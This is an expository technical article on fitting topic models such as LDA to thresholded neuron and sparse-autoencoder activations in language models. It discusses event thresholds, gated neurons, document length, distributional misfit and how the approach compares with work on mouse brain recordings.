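# Topic models applied to discretised neuron activations in language models

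## Latent Dirichlet allocation and the units of a language model

A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One of the best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). Given several thousand newspaper articles and no labels, LDA might return one group headed by "court", "judge" and "appeal" and another headed by "goal", "match" and "league". It would also estimate how much of each article comes from each group.

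LDA works on counts, and the items counted don't have to be words. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, units that each output a number at every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A researcher can run a passage about a court case through the model and count how many times each neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. The passage becomes a list of counts, such as four for neuron 12, two for neuron 907 and one for neuron 3,310. With lists from ten thousand passages, LDA can run on them just as it would on the word counts of articles. If neurons 12 and 907 often appear in the same lists, LDA will tend to group them, and the researcher can check what the passages where that group is strong have in common. It is harder to tell whether the group reveals something about the network, because passages about courts resemble one another before any network processes them.

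An event is one discrete occurrence, such as "neuron 12 exceeded its threshold at this token", and it takes the place of a word. A document is the stretch of text over which events are counted together. A topic is a probability distribution over events, and a document's topic proportions are the share of each topic in it.

Researchers already count neuron activations over texts for other purposes. Tang and colleagues (2024) devised a measure based on how often each neuron activates on text in each of several languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the same measure. Normalising these frequencies gives each neuron a probability distribution over languages. A neuron whose distribution has low entropy, meaning that nearly all its activity falls on one or two languages, is a candidate for a language-specific neuron. This method requires text labelled by language, whereas LDA needs no such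 labels and forms its groups from co-occurrence alone.

### The generative model

LDA is a recipe for producing documents at random. Fitting it means finding topics under which the recipe could plausibly have produced the documents at hand. With K topics, a number that the researcher fixes in advance, the recipe for a document d runs as follows:

1. Draw the topic proportions, a list of K shares that add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
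2. For each event in the document, draw a topic at random according to those shares.
3. Draw the event itself from that topic's distribution over the W possible events.

Suppose a passage is 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2, and "neuron 12 fired" has probability 0.02 under topic 1 and 0.001 under topic 2. The probability that an event in the passage is a firing of neuron 12 is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0143. Latent Dirichlet allocation draws a topic separately for each event, so a passage can mix several topics, whereas a simple clustering model would pick one cluster for the whole passage and draw every event from it.

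The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of shares. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, interpret its parameter α as an imaginary count of how many times each topic had appeared in a document before any of its words were observed. A large α therefore makes the shares more equal. When α is below 1, the distribution favours lists in which a few topics have nearly all of the share.

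A second parameter, η, plays the same role for topics. Each topic's distribution over events comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η, and a small η favours topics that concentrate on few events. In *Finding scientific topics*, Griffiths and Steyvers (2004) modelled scientific abstracts and expected a large η, which they call β, to give a few topics on the scale of whole disciplines, and a small one to give more topics, on specific areas of research. In a later chapter, they recommend α = 50/K and η = 0.01 for many text collections, but warn that good choices depend on the number of topics and the size of the vocabulary. For neurons, those values are a starting point at best, because a neuron may fire far more often in a passage than an ordinary word occurs in it.

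LDA ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a document doesn't change its probability. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Blei and colleagues distinguish it from independence, because the words are independent only once the topic proportions are known. Until then, one legal term makes another more likely. When LDA is applied to neurons, this assumption discards where in the passage each neuron fired, including whether two neurons fired at the same token or fifty tokens apart.

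"Latent Dirichlet Allocation" notes that the model also suits discrete data other than text. In a footnote, it explains that the word "topic" is used for intuition and that it makes "no epistemological claims" about these variables beyond their use in representing probability distributions. Likewise, without further evidence, a group of neurons that LDA returns should be treated only as a way to represent a probability distribution.

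### Fitting by collapsed Gibbs sampling

The recipe leads from topics to documents, and fitting has to go the other way. An exact answer is out of reach, because n events and K topics allow K^n different assignments of topics to events. Griffiths and Steyvers get round this with collapsed Gibbs sampling, a procedure that visits one event at a time and redraws its topic while all the other assignments stand. "Collapsed" means that the mathematics averages over every possible set of topic proportions and topic distributions, which leaves only the assignments to keep track of. For an event of type w in document d, the probability of topic k obeys

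P(topic k) ∝ (n_dk + α) × (n_kw + η) / (n_k + Wη)

The counts all leave out the event under consideration:

- n_dk is the number of events in document d that currently have topic k.
- n_kw is the number of occurrences of w, across all documents, that currently have topic k.
- n_k is the number of events of any type that currently have topic k.
- W is the number of different events in the vocabulary, and α and η are the two Dirichlet parameters.

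The first factor is large when topic k is already common in the document. The second is large when occurrences of w make up a large share of topic k. The published formula also divides the first factor by the document's length plus Kα, but that number is the same for every topic, so it cancels.

One step with small numbers shows how the factors combine. Let α = 1, η = 0.5 and W = 4, with two topics.

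| | n_dk | n_kw | n_k | First factor | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 6 | 8 | 40 | 7 | 8.5/42 = 0.202 | 1.417 |
| Topic 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 1.5/52 = 0.029 | 0.058 |

Dividing each product by their sum gives topic 1 a probability of about 96% and topic 2 about 4%. The document favours topic 1 by a factor of 3.5, and the event favours it by a factor of 7. The sampler draws a topic at random using these probabilities, so it still assigns the event to topic 2 about once in 25 tries. These occasional draws of the less likely topic help the sampler move away from a poor set of assignments.

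A run begins by assigning each event a random topic. For each event in turn, the sampler subtracts the event from the counts, applies the formula, draws a topic and adds the event back under its new topic. Steyvers and Griffiths discard the early passes through the data, which still reflect the random start, and then save assignments at regular intervals. From the saved counts, the estimated probability of event w under topic k is (n_kw + η)/(n_k + Wη), which is the second factor of the formula with every event included. The estimated share of topic k in document d is (n_dk + α)/(n_d + Kα), where n_d is the number of events in the document.

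Their chapter tests this on sixteen tiny documents that mix two known topics. One topic gives equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the other to "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes of the sampler, the estimated word probabilities were between 0.25 and 0.40, compared with a true value of one third for each. The word "bank" belongs to both topics, and the sampler assigns each occurrence to a topic based on the other words in the same document.

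In a test closer to the neuron case, the 2004 paper by Griffiths and Steyvers applied LDA to 2,000 generated images of 5 × 5 pixels. Each image was a document, each pixel was a word, and the pixel's brightness was the number of times the word occurred. The images were generated from ten hidden topics shaped like horizontal and vertical bars, though most look like noise to the eye. Gibbs sampling recovered the bars, and two other fitting methods did so more slowly. A layer of neurons provides data in the same form, a fixed array of units with a count for each, once its activations have been turned into discrete events. However, the images contained real topics because they were generated from LDA's own model. No one knows beforehand whether neuron activations arise in a similar way, and LDA will return K topics even if they don't.

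### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the first half of the feed-forward step in a form that amounts to

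a = σ(Mx + b)

Here x is the token's vector after normalisation, M is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to about zero. Each entry of a is one neuron's activation. A second matrix converts a back into a vector of the original size, which the layer adds to the token's running total.

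Reading off single entries of a is reasonable because σ acts on each entry separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The running total between layers has no privileged basis. One could transform it, undo the transformation in the weights that read it, and have the same model with different entries, so no single entry of that vector is special. A privileged basis encourages the network's features, meaning recognisable properties of the input, to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

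Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Gurnee and colleagues found examples in Pythia, a family of openly available models that are small by present standards. They looked for neurons that respond to a compound such as "prime factors" but to neither of its words in other combinations, and found many that seemed nearly perfect. On a wider body of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One of them, in the second layer of the smallest model, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses fell inside German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who had looked only at those 20 would have thought it detected a fragment of German.

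Newer work reports mixed neurons at a higher level of abstraction too. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) places the neurons of one middle layer on a triangle according to their shares in recurring kinds of context, in subject matter and in language. Few neurons sit near a corner, so most are mixed. According to the paper, the set of neurons involved distinguishes one such pattern from another, which is some encouragement for a method that looks for sets of neurons.

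The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature makes others look slightly active, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so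 interference does less harm. Elhage and colleagues left open how far real language models behave like these small networks.

LDA can partly handle polysemanticity. A neuron, like the word "bank", can have high probability under several topics, and LDA uses the other events in the document to infer which topic a given firing belongs to. This works only if the neuron's different uses occur in documents that also differ in other ways. Passage counts also lose some of the structure involved in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations they observed, although each neuron alone fired on many other things. The signal depends on the three being active at the same token, but counts over a whole passage show only that all three fired somewhere in it.

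### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in the hope of pulling superposed features apart. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, taken from some point in the language model, the standard encoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

where E and e are learned weights and offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, and training pushes most of its entries to zero at any one token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

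x̂ = Df + c

with another learned matrix D and offset c. Each entry of f, together with the matching column of D, is one SAE feature: the column is its direction in activation space and the entry is its strength at that token.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give in an equivalent form up to constants:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

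The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the total feature strength multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Implementations commonly hold the columns of D to a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries of f.

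LDA can also use SAE features as its vocabulary, so that an event is "feature 4,071 was active" instead of "neuron 12 fired". Many features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they describe the language model less directly because they also depend on the SAE's training. Girrbach and Akata note that SAEs have been criticised for failures in steering (changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations).

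### Three aims for a topic model

People have combined topic models with neural networks for quite different purposes, and the word "interpretability" tends to blur them.

One use of topic models is to interpret a network's predictions by fitting topics to its input text. Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019), in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, applied this approach to 1,337 interviews with 36 basketball players. They trained networks to predict from an interview whether the player would exceed his recent average on each of seven measures in the next game. Their best text-only network, built on the language model BERT, predicted personal fouls correctly 57.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. They fitted LDA with 36 topics to the interview texts and, for each measure, looked for the topic most strongly associated with the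 network's positive predictions.

For fouls, the chosen topic's top words were "aggressive", "defensively" and "guard", and for points they were "fun", "star" and "see". On six of the seven measures, the network's average confidence rose steadily with the share of the chosen topic. The paper's conclusion counts six of the seven topics as intuitively related to their measures, but its discussion calls the topics for both shot-distance measures seemingly unrelated. The selection rule adds up each topic's shares over all test interviews, with a plus sign for positive predictions and a minus sign for negative ones, so a topic that is common in every interview can be chosen because positive predictions outnumber negative ones.

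The topics in this analysis describe the interviews and are not derived from activations, so they would have been the same if the network had never been trained. Oved and colleagues used the same topics to compare BERT with an older kind of network, whose predictions correlated with the topics less strongly. Such a correlation supports a reasonable guess about what the predictor responds to, but the predictor may instead respond to something else in aggressive-sounding interviews. The study did not alter any text to test this.

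Topic models can also be fitted to activations to describe texts better. A language model's internal state reflects context that word counts miss, so topics fitted to activations may sort a collection of texts more sensibly than topics fitted to words. Zheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Girrbach and Akata, adapt existing topic models to take SAE features as their input tokens. Researchers usually evaluate such topics by checking whether each topic's top words belong together and whether the topics differ from one another. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the network itself relies on the groupings.

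The most demanding purpose of a topic model here is to explain the network. A topic over neurons would have to correspond to something the later computation depends on, so that changing the pattern changes the output in a specific and predictable way. Gurnee and colleagues provide such evidence for single neurons. They found a neuron that is active almost only on French text and fixed its activation at zero. In the smallest Pythia model, the prediction error on French rose by 8% on average, while other languages were nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same operation on one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, so a neuron can track French very well and still contribute little to predicting it.

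A topic model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. Neurons that fire together on legal passages could be excellent for indexing a collection of legal documents even if deleting those neurons did not change how the language model handles law. Conversely, neurons that close quotation marks may be essential to the output but useless for describing texts, because quotation marks appear in documents on every subject. Coherent topics from activations are therefore good evidence that the activations carry information about the text, but a claim that the topics explain the network has to be supported by interventions.

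## How activations are turned into words and documents

Running a text through one layer of a language model produces a table of numbers, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. LDA takes counts as input, so a researcher has to decide which numbers to treat as events and what stretch of text to count them over. These two decisions limit what a topic can mean, because LDA is fitted only to the resulting counts.

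### Rules for events

Take a neuron with these activations over ten tokens:

0, 0.1, 0, 2.0, 0.3, 0, 1.5, 0, 0.2, 0

The neuron has 5 events if every activation above zero counts, and 2 if only activations above 1.0 count. The lower threshold captures how often the neuron was active at all, but it also lets in more of the interference that superposition produces. Raising the threshold limits the count to strong activations and loses any information carried by weak ones.

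Using one threshold for every neuron is hard to justify because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and offset by ten and dividing its output weights by ten would leave the model's outputs unchanged. But the neuron's activations would be ten times larger and would exceed 1.0 at four of the ten tokens. Computing a percentile separately for each neuron avoids this problem. The 80th percentile is the value that 80% of the neuron's activations fall below.

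| Rule | Events | Events with activations ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Above 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 80th percentile of all values | 2 | 2 |
| Above the 80th percentile of non-zero values | 1 | 1 |

For the original activations, interpolating between neighbouring values gives the two percentile thresholds as 0.54 and 1.6. In practice, ten tokens are far too few to estimate these thresholds. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) uses the 80th percentile of non-zero values for SAE features and estimates it from the SAE's training data.

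The two percentile rules affect rarely active units differently. Thresholding at a percentile of all values makes every neuron fire on the same share of the reference text. A neuron that responds only to German would fire on 20% of tokens even if only 1% of the text were German, so most of its events would be noise. Thresholding at a percentile of non-zero values preserves differences in frequency, so a feature active on 0.5% of tokens has events on 0.1%, and a feature active on 5% has events on 1%.

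Other rules compare the neurons at one token with each other. Several come from research on making language models cheaper to run, which looks for activations small enough to skip. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compared these:

- Top-k keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values.
- Top-p keeps the fewest activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total.
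- Max-p keeps every activation whose absolute value is at least p times the largest.

Suppose four neurons have absolute values of 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a token. Top-k with k = 1 keeps one of them, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps two, and max-p with p = 0.1 keeps all four. If a fifth neuron has an activation of 100, all three rules keep only that neuron. Such outliers occur in language models. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that they cause odd sparsity values in the largest Gemma 3 model, and warn that thresholds designed around outliers may be unstable on unfamiliar data.

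Under any of these rules, whether an activation of 1.5 counts as an event depends on the other neurons' activations. Top-k also fixes the total number of events, so with k = 50, a passage of 100 tokens always has 5,000. When one neuron enters the top 50, another has to leave, so two neurons' events can be negatively correlated only because the number of places is fixed.

A researcher can also define two events for each unit, one for unusually high activity and one for unusually low activity. Hathway and Goodman (2019) did this with recordings of mouse brain cells in *Neural Topic Modelling*. The low-activity event makes little sense for a ReLU neuron, because its lowest value is zero, which is usually also its most common value, but it is more sensible for neurons that can be strongly negative, including those in most current language models.

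### Smooth and gated neurons

A percentile of non-zero values suits SAE features because a standard SAE outputs exactly zero for most features at any token. A feature's non-zero values mark where it was active, and the percentile selects the strongest of them. Many neurons have no such division between active and inactive. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with different activation functions. They found that 94.8% of the outputs were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape.

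For a SiLU neuron, the 80th percentile of non-zero values is therefore practically the 80th percentile of all values. Each layer of the model has 8,960 neurons, so the rule would produce about 1,800 events per token in each layer, compared with about 90 in the ReLU version, where only 5.2% of the values are non-zero. This difference has little to do with how well a model works. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with ReLU, SiLU and GELU, another smooth function, performed very similarly but differed in sparsity.

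In the ReLU model that Lomeli and colleagues trained, a large fraction of the neurons were useless because their input weights were close to zero. A percentile threshold adapts to any scale, so it could count as many events from the tiny fluctuations of these dead neurons as from the activations of working ones. Also requiring a minimum activation strength would exclude the dead neurons.

Most current models also use gated neurons, which need a more complicated formula than the one given earlier for a single neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated design is still SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron computes two numbers from the token's vector, a gate value g and an input value u, each with its own weights. Its activation is

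a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish is another name for SiLU. It is positive when g is positive and slightly negative when g is negative, but it never falls below about −0.28. Since u can have either sign, there are four combinations:

| Gate value g | Input value u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.88 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

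A threshold of 0.5 would count the top and bottom rows as the same event, although the token's vector matched the neuron's weights in opposite ways. A negative gate can also reverse a neuron's effect. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes neurons that normally strengthen a direction in the token's vector but weaken it when the gate is slightly negative.

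Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. For example, one neuron in its last layer has output weights that correspond closely to the word "again". At 67.7% of tokens, g was positive and u negative, and the strongest of these activations mostly preceded adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". When both were positive, Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern. When both were negative, which happened at 17.34% of tokens, the strongest activations came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once".

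Those interpretable activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A threshold of 2.0 would therefore miss all of them, and a threshold of 1.0 could mix them with positive activations that show no pattern. This example shows that looking only at a gated neuron's largest activations can miss the interpretable ones, but one selected neuron does not establish how common the problem is.

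The sign of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary, so a rule that keeps only positive activations is too. Negating both the neuron's up-projection weights and its output weights flips the sign of every activation but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Taking absolute values avoids this problem, but merges all four combinations of gate and up-projection signs. A more careful rule would treat each combination as a separate event with its own threshold. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the vocabulary for one layer would grow to 57,344 events, and each event would have fewer occurrences from which to estimate its topics.

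Some gated models avoid this difficulty. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) applies ReLU to both numbers before multiplying them, so the activation is zero unless both are positive. A percentile of the non-zero values would work in such a model much as it does for an SAE feature.

### The choice of document

Two neurons can both fire on the same token, in the same sentence, or in the same book. The span of text treated as a document determines which of these co-occurrences LDA can detect.

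If each token is a document, a topic can group only neurons that fire at the same token. This preserves patterns such as the one Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security", in which three neurons have to be active together. Attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens, so such a topic can still reflect context. But two neurons that fire separately on successive words of the same phrase would never appear in the same document.

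A window of perhaps twenty tokens would put those two neurons in the same document. It could also link a neuron that fires when a quotation opens with one that fires when it closes, although the counts would not record which came first. A passage of several hundred tokens is better suited to subject matter and style, because neurons for "judge" and "appeal" may fire several sentences apart. If the document is a whole text, topics can capture its genre or language, but a biography's counts would combine its subject's schooling, career and death.

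Research on language-specific neurons, such as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), pools text even further, by language. This can show which languages a neuron responds to most strongly, but not which neurons fire together within a text.

When documents are longer, more neurons can co-occur merely because the text has a common subject. Counts from shorter documents more closely reflect individual steps of the computation, but two neurons may still fire at the same token only because both respond to the same word.

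Length also affects how much LDA can learn about a document. Suppose there are 50 topics and α = 1. If all 8 events in a document belong to one topic, the formula for topic shares given earlier gives that topic a share of 9/58, or about 16%. With 800 events, the share would be 801/850, or about 94%. The estimate for a short document depends mostly on α. Zheng and colleagues used documents ranging from online comments averaging 40 tokens to Wikipedia articles averaging 2,664, so a setting that works for one collection may fail for another.

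Counting how often a neuron fires in a document is better than recording only whether it fired, because nearly every neuron may fire at least once in a long passage. If a neuron must instead fire at every token, few may qualify in a long text. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) reports that the set of neurons active at every token shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer, even with a threshold that silences only 10% of activations. A neuron that had a 90% chance of firing independently at each token would fire at all of 40 consecutive tokens only 1.5% of the time.

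Researchers must also decide whether to split a text into documents before or after running the model. Splitting it first removes the earlier context for the opening tokens of each document, which can change which neurons fire. Splitting it afterwards keeps that context but makes neighbouring documents less independent, because the activations in one partly reflect the text of the one before.

### Units that fire nearly everywhere

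In topic models of text, researchers usually delete words such as "the" because they appear in almost every document and would take up a large part of every topic. Zheng and colleagues filter SAE features in a similar way. They remove features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in the SAE's training data, features that appear in more than 90% of the documents, and features whose descriptions concern matters such as grammar or formatting. They call this filtering crucial because the models did poorly without it, but they do not separate the effect of the frequency limits from that of filtering by description.

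Limits on frequency do not transfer easily to smooth neurons. If each neuron's threshold is its 80th percentile, all of them fire on about 20% of tokens, and a limit of 1% on events would remove the entire vocabulary. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, they all fire on about 1%, and the limit would not separate them. A more useful criterion would be how unevenly a neuron's events are distributed across documents. Three hundred events in ten documents distinguish those documents from others much better than one event in each of three hundred documents does.

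The effect of a limit on the share of documents a feature can appear in also depends on document length. If a feature had events on 0.1% of tokens, and these occurred independently, it would appear in about 4% of 40-token comments but 93% of 2,664-token articles, so a 90% limit would delete it from the article data. But Zheng and colleagues kept 8,746 features for the Wikipedia articles and 8,750 for the comments, so few features can have been both that common and that evenly spread.

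Deleting a neuron because it fires everywhere is reasonable when the aim is to describe texts, but riskier when the aim is to explain the network, because the output may still depend on that neuron.

### Why the multinomial distribution does not fit

LDA fills a document one position at a time, which suits text because each position holds one word. In the version Girrbach and Akata describe, the number of positions comes from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. But hundreds of neurons may fire at a single token, so to apply LDA, a researcher has to treat the total number of firings as the document's length and ignore the number of tokens.

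Given a total of N events, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which is equivalent to drawing N times from a list of neurons with fixed probabilities. Any number of those draws can land on the same neuron, but a real neuron can fire at most once per token, so its count can't exceed the number of tokens.

Suppose a document has ten tokens and thirty events, and one neuron fired at every token, so it accounts for one third of the events. If LDA gives the neuron a probability of one third and draws thirty events, the expected count is ten, which is correct. But the probability of a count above ten is about 42%, even though such a count is impossible because a neuron can fire at most once per token.

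The problem is even clearer in one-token documents. If 8,960 neurons were equally likely and LDA drew 1,800 events for a single token, about 160 neurons would fire more than once at that token. The misfit is negligible for units that fire rarely in long documents, because their counts are very unlikely to come near the limit.

A binomial distribution respects the limit. It treats each of the document's T tokens as an opportunity for the neuron to fire, with probability q, so that

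P(count = c) = C(T, c) × q^c × (1 − q)^(T − c)

where C(T, c) is the number of ways to choose c tokens out of T. The count can only be between 0 and T. For the ten-token neuron above, with a threshold of 1.0 and q = 0.2, the probability of exactly two events is 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 30%. In a topic model, q is an average over topics. If a neuron fires with probability 0.9 under topic 1 and 0.1 under topic 2, and the document is 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2, then q is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

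In LDA, a topic's probabilities over all events add up to one, so raising one neuron's probability must lower others. In a binomial model, each neuron has its own probability, so fifty neurons can each have a probability of 0.9 under the same topic. The binomial model also counts the tokens at which a neuron did not fire. Suppose two neurons fire five times each in one ten-token document and once each in another. The proportions are the same in both documents, so in LDA they differ only in their total number of firings. A binomial model would estimate a firing probability for each neuron of 0.5 in the first document and 0.1 in the second.

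Zheng and colleagues use both distributions. They keep the multinomial in their adaptation of LDA because existing fitting algorithms, including the collapsed Gibbs sampler, rely on it. They use the binomial in their adaptation of a different topic model because a feature activates at most once per token. The binomial describes frequently firing neurons better, but it treats tokens as independent, whereas a neuron that responds to German is likely to fire many times in a row. With top-k events, exactly k neurons must fire at every token, and neither distribution enforces this.

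### What the counts leave out

With a threshold of 1.0, activations of 1.5 and 2.0 become identical events, and an activation of 0.3 is treated as zero. One could define separate events for moderate and strong activations, but LDA would treat them as unrelated words. An activation of 2.0 could instead count twice, just as Griffiths and Steyvers let a pixel's brightness set how many times it occurs. A single outlier could then outweigh the rest of the passage, and the binomial limit would no longer apply.

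Discarding activation strength may do little harm when the goal is to describe texts. Zheng and colleagues tried SAE activation strengths in place of counts in a topic model based on clustering, and their automatic settings search consistently chose counts. The search selected for topics whose top features occur together and differ from those of other topics, so the result does not show that strength is unimportant to the network.

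Research on skipping small activations gives a better idea of which ones a network can do without. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) uses a bound on an error measure to set the threshold below which activations are skipped, so the threshold depends on the activations' effect. Szatkowski and colleagues measured the share of activations they could set to zero while the model retained at least 99% of its performance. For the activations of gated neurons, the share was about 52% in Llama 3.1 8B and 74% in Gemma 3 27B. In the Llama model, that leaves roughly 6,900 active neurons per layer at each token. Recording only the strongest 1% as events would omit many activations that contribute to the output, even if the resulting topics looked coherent.

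Counting also removes the order of events. Two events in ten tokens can be arranged in 45 ways, all of which give the same count. The loss is smaller than it would be for words, because an activation at one token can already depend on the order of the tokens before it. But the counts cannot show whether neuron 12 tends to fire just before neuron 907, which could be a clue that one influences the other. A researcher could count "12 and then 907 within three tokens" as its own event, but a single Llama 3.1 8B layer has more than 200 million such ordered pairs. The researcher would have to choose some of them in advance, and no topic could include the omitted pairs.

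## What a topic over neurons is, and how stable it is

A topic over neurons is a list of W probabilities that add up to one. Each is the probability of drawing a particular event in the vocabulary from the topic.

An event's probability under a topic is different from the probability that the event came from that topic. In the earlier example, "neuron 12 fired" had probability 0.02 under topic 1, which made up 70% of the passage, and 0.0143 in the passage overall. A firing of neuron 12 there came from topic 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.02/0.0143, or about 98%, even though such firings make up only 2% of the topic. Conversely, a neuron that fires constantly may be at the top of every topic's list without indicating any particular topic. Anyone who describes a topic by its ten most probable events should therefore also compare each probability with the event's overall frequency.

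### Clusters, components and circuits

Hard clustering puts each neuron in only one group, so a neuron that responds both to "prime factors" and to fragments of German would have to be grouped with either mathematics or German. LDA can include it in both topics.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. A component can give neuron 12 a weight of 0.7 and neuron 907 a weight of −0.7, which describes documents where one has high activation and the other has low activation. A topic has no negative weights, so it cannot express this contrast unless unusually low activation of neuron 907 is counted as a separate event. Components also come in a fixed order, and the first five stay the same whether one computes five or fifty. Steyvers and Griffiths note that a topic model must instead be fitted separately for each number of topics.

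Non-negative matrix factorisation is a closer relative, which approximates a table of activity as a sum of patterns with no negative entries. *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus* uses it to find groups of neurons that are active together in a small region of the brainstem. The paper justifies the method by arguing that ruling out negative values is a minimal and biologically grounded assumption for nerve impulses.

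A circuit consists of neurons and the connections through which they influence one another. LDA does not model these connections. Linderman and Adams (2016), in *Bayesian latent structure discovery from multi-neuron recordings*, describe a model that estimates them from the timing of each neuron's impulses, which LDA discards. In a language model, a topic over one layer's neurons cannot be a circuit, because those neurons compute their activations in parallel from the same vector and so cannot influence one another while the model reads a text.

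### Topics in recordings from mouse brains

Hathway and Goodman tested the method on a recording of 367 neurons from a single electrode that passed through a mouse's visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. The mouse watched black and white squares appear on a grey background. Each neuron had two possible events, raised and lowered firing, so the vocabulary had up to 734 events. Each document was a time window with at least one square on the screen.

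Because LDA can produce a different solution from each random start, Hathway and Goodman ran it 100 times with different seeds. They grouped the topics from all the runs with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. The topics in each cluster all came from separate runs, so a cluster's size is the number of runs in which its topic appeared. This ranged from 16 to all 100.

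For each cluster, they took the ten events with the highest average weights, located the neurons on the electrode and mapped how probable the events were for each position of a square on the screen. In about a third of the clusters, the events were concentrated on a stretch of electrode between 0.4 and 1 mm long, and the edges of these stretches closely matched the boundaries between the three brain regions. About a third of the clusters had a visual receptive field, a small part of the screen where a square made the events unusually likely or unlikely. Some clusters had both properties, so at least about a third had neither.

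LDA received no information about where the neurons or the squares were, so the match with anatomy and with the screen is evidence that co-occurrence alone can recover meaningful groups. However, Hathway and Goodman do not compare these fractions with results from shuffled data, and they give neither the number of topics per run nor the firing rates that counted as raised or lowered. The number of topics matters for judging stability, because three broad topics would probably be easier to recover in a repeat run than fifty.

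The paper reports three findings only as "data not shown": the clusters were homogeneous on visual inspection, a set of topics responded only to black squares, and the weights were not driven solely by how often each event occurred or by the order of the input. The third is the most important because, if frequency did explain the weights, the same frequently active neurons would appear at the top of the topics in every run, and the topics would look stable for that reason alone.

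A second analysis used only the neurons in the visual cortex. Its topics split what had been one larger receptive field into mostly separate parts, and the black-square topics appeared only in this analysis. So the level of detail depends on which neurons are in the vocabulary. This is presumably also true of language models, where topics fitted to one layer could be finer than topics fitted to all layers together.

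Neurons near one another on the electrode may be connected, or they may only receive similar input, and Hathway and Goodman say they cannot tell which from their data. The animal's behaviour is another possible common cause. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and found that their spontaneous activity was partly related to what the mouse was doing. A topic could therefore group neurons that are active whenever the animal runs. Hathway and Goodman also argue that topics are relevant to the brain if other neurons can detect their events, but co-occurrence cannot show that the brain uses the topics.

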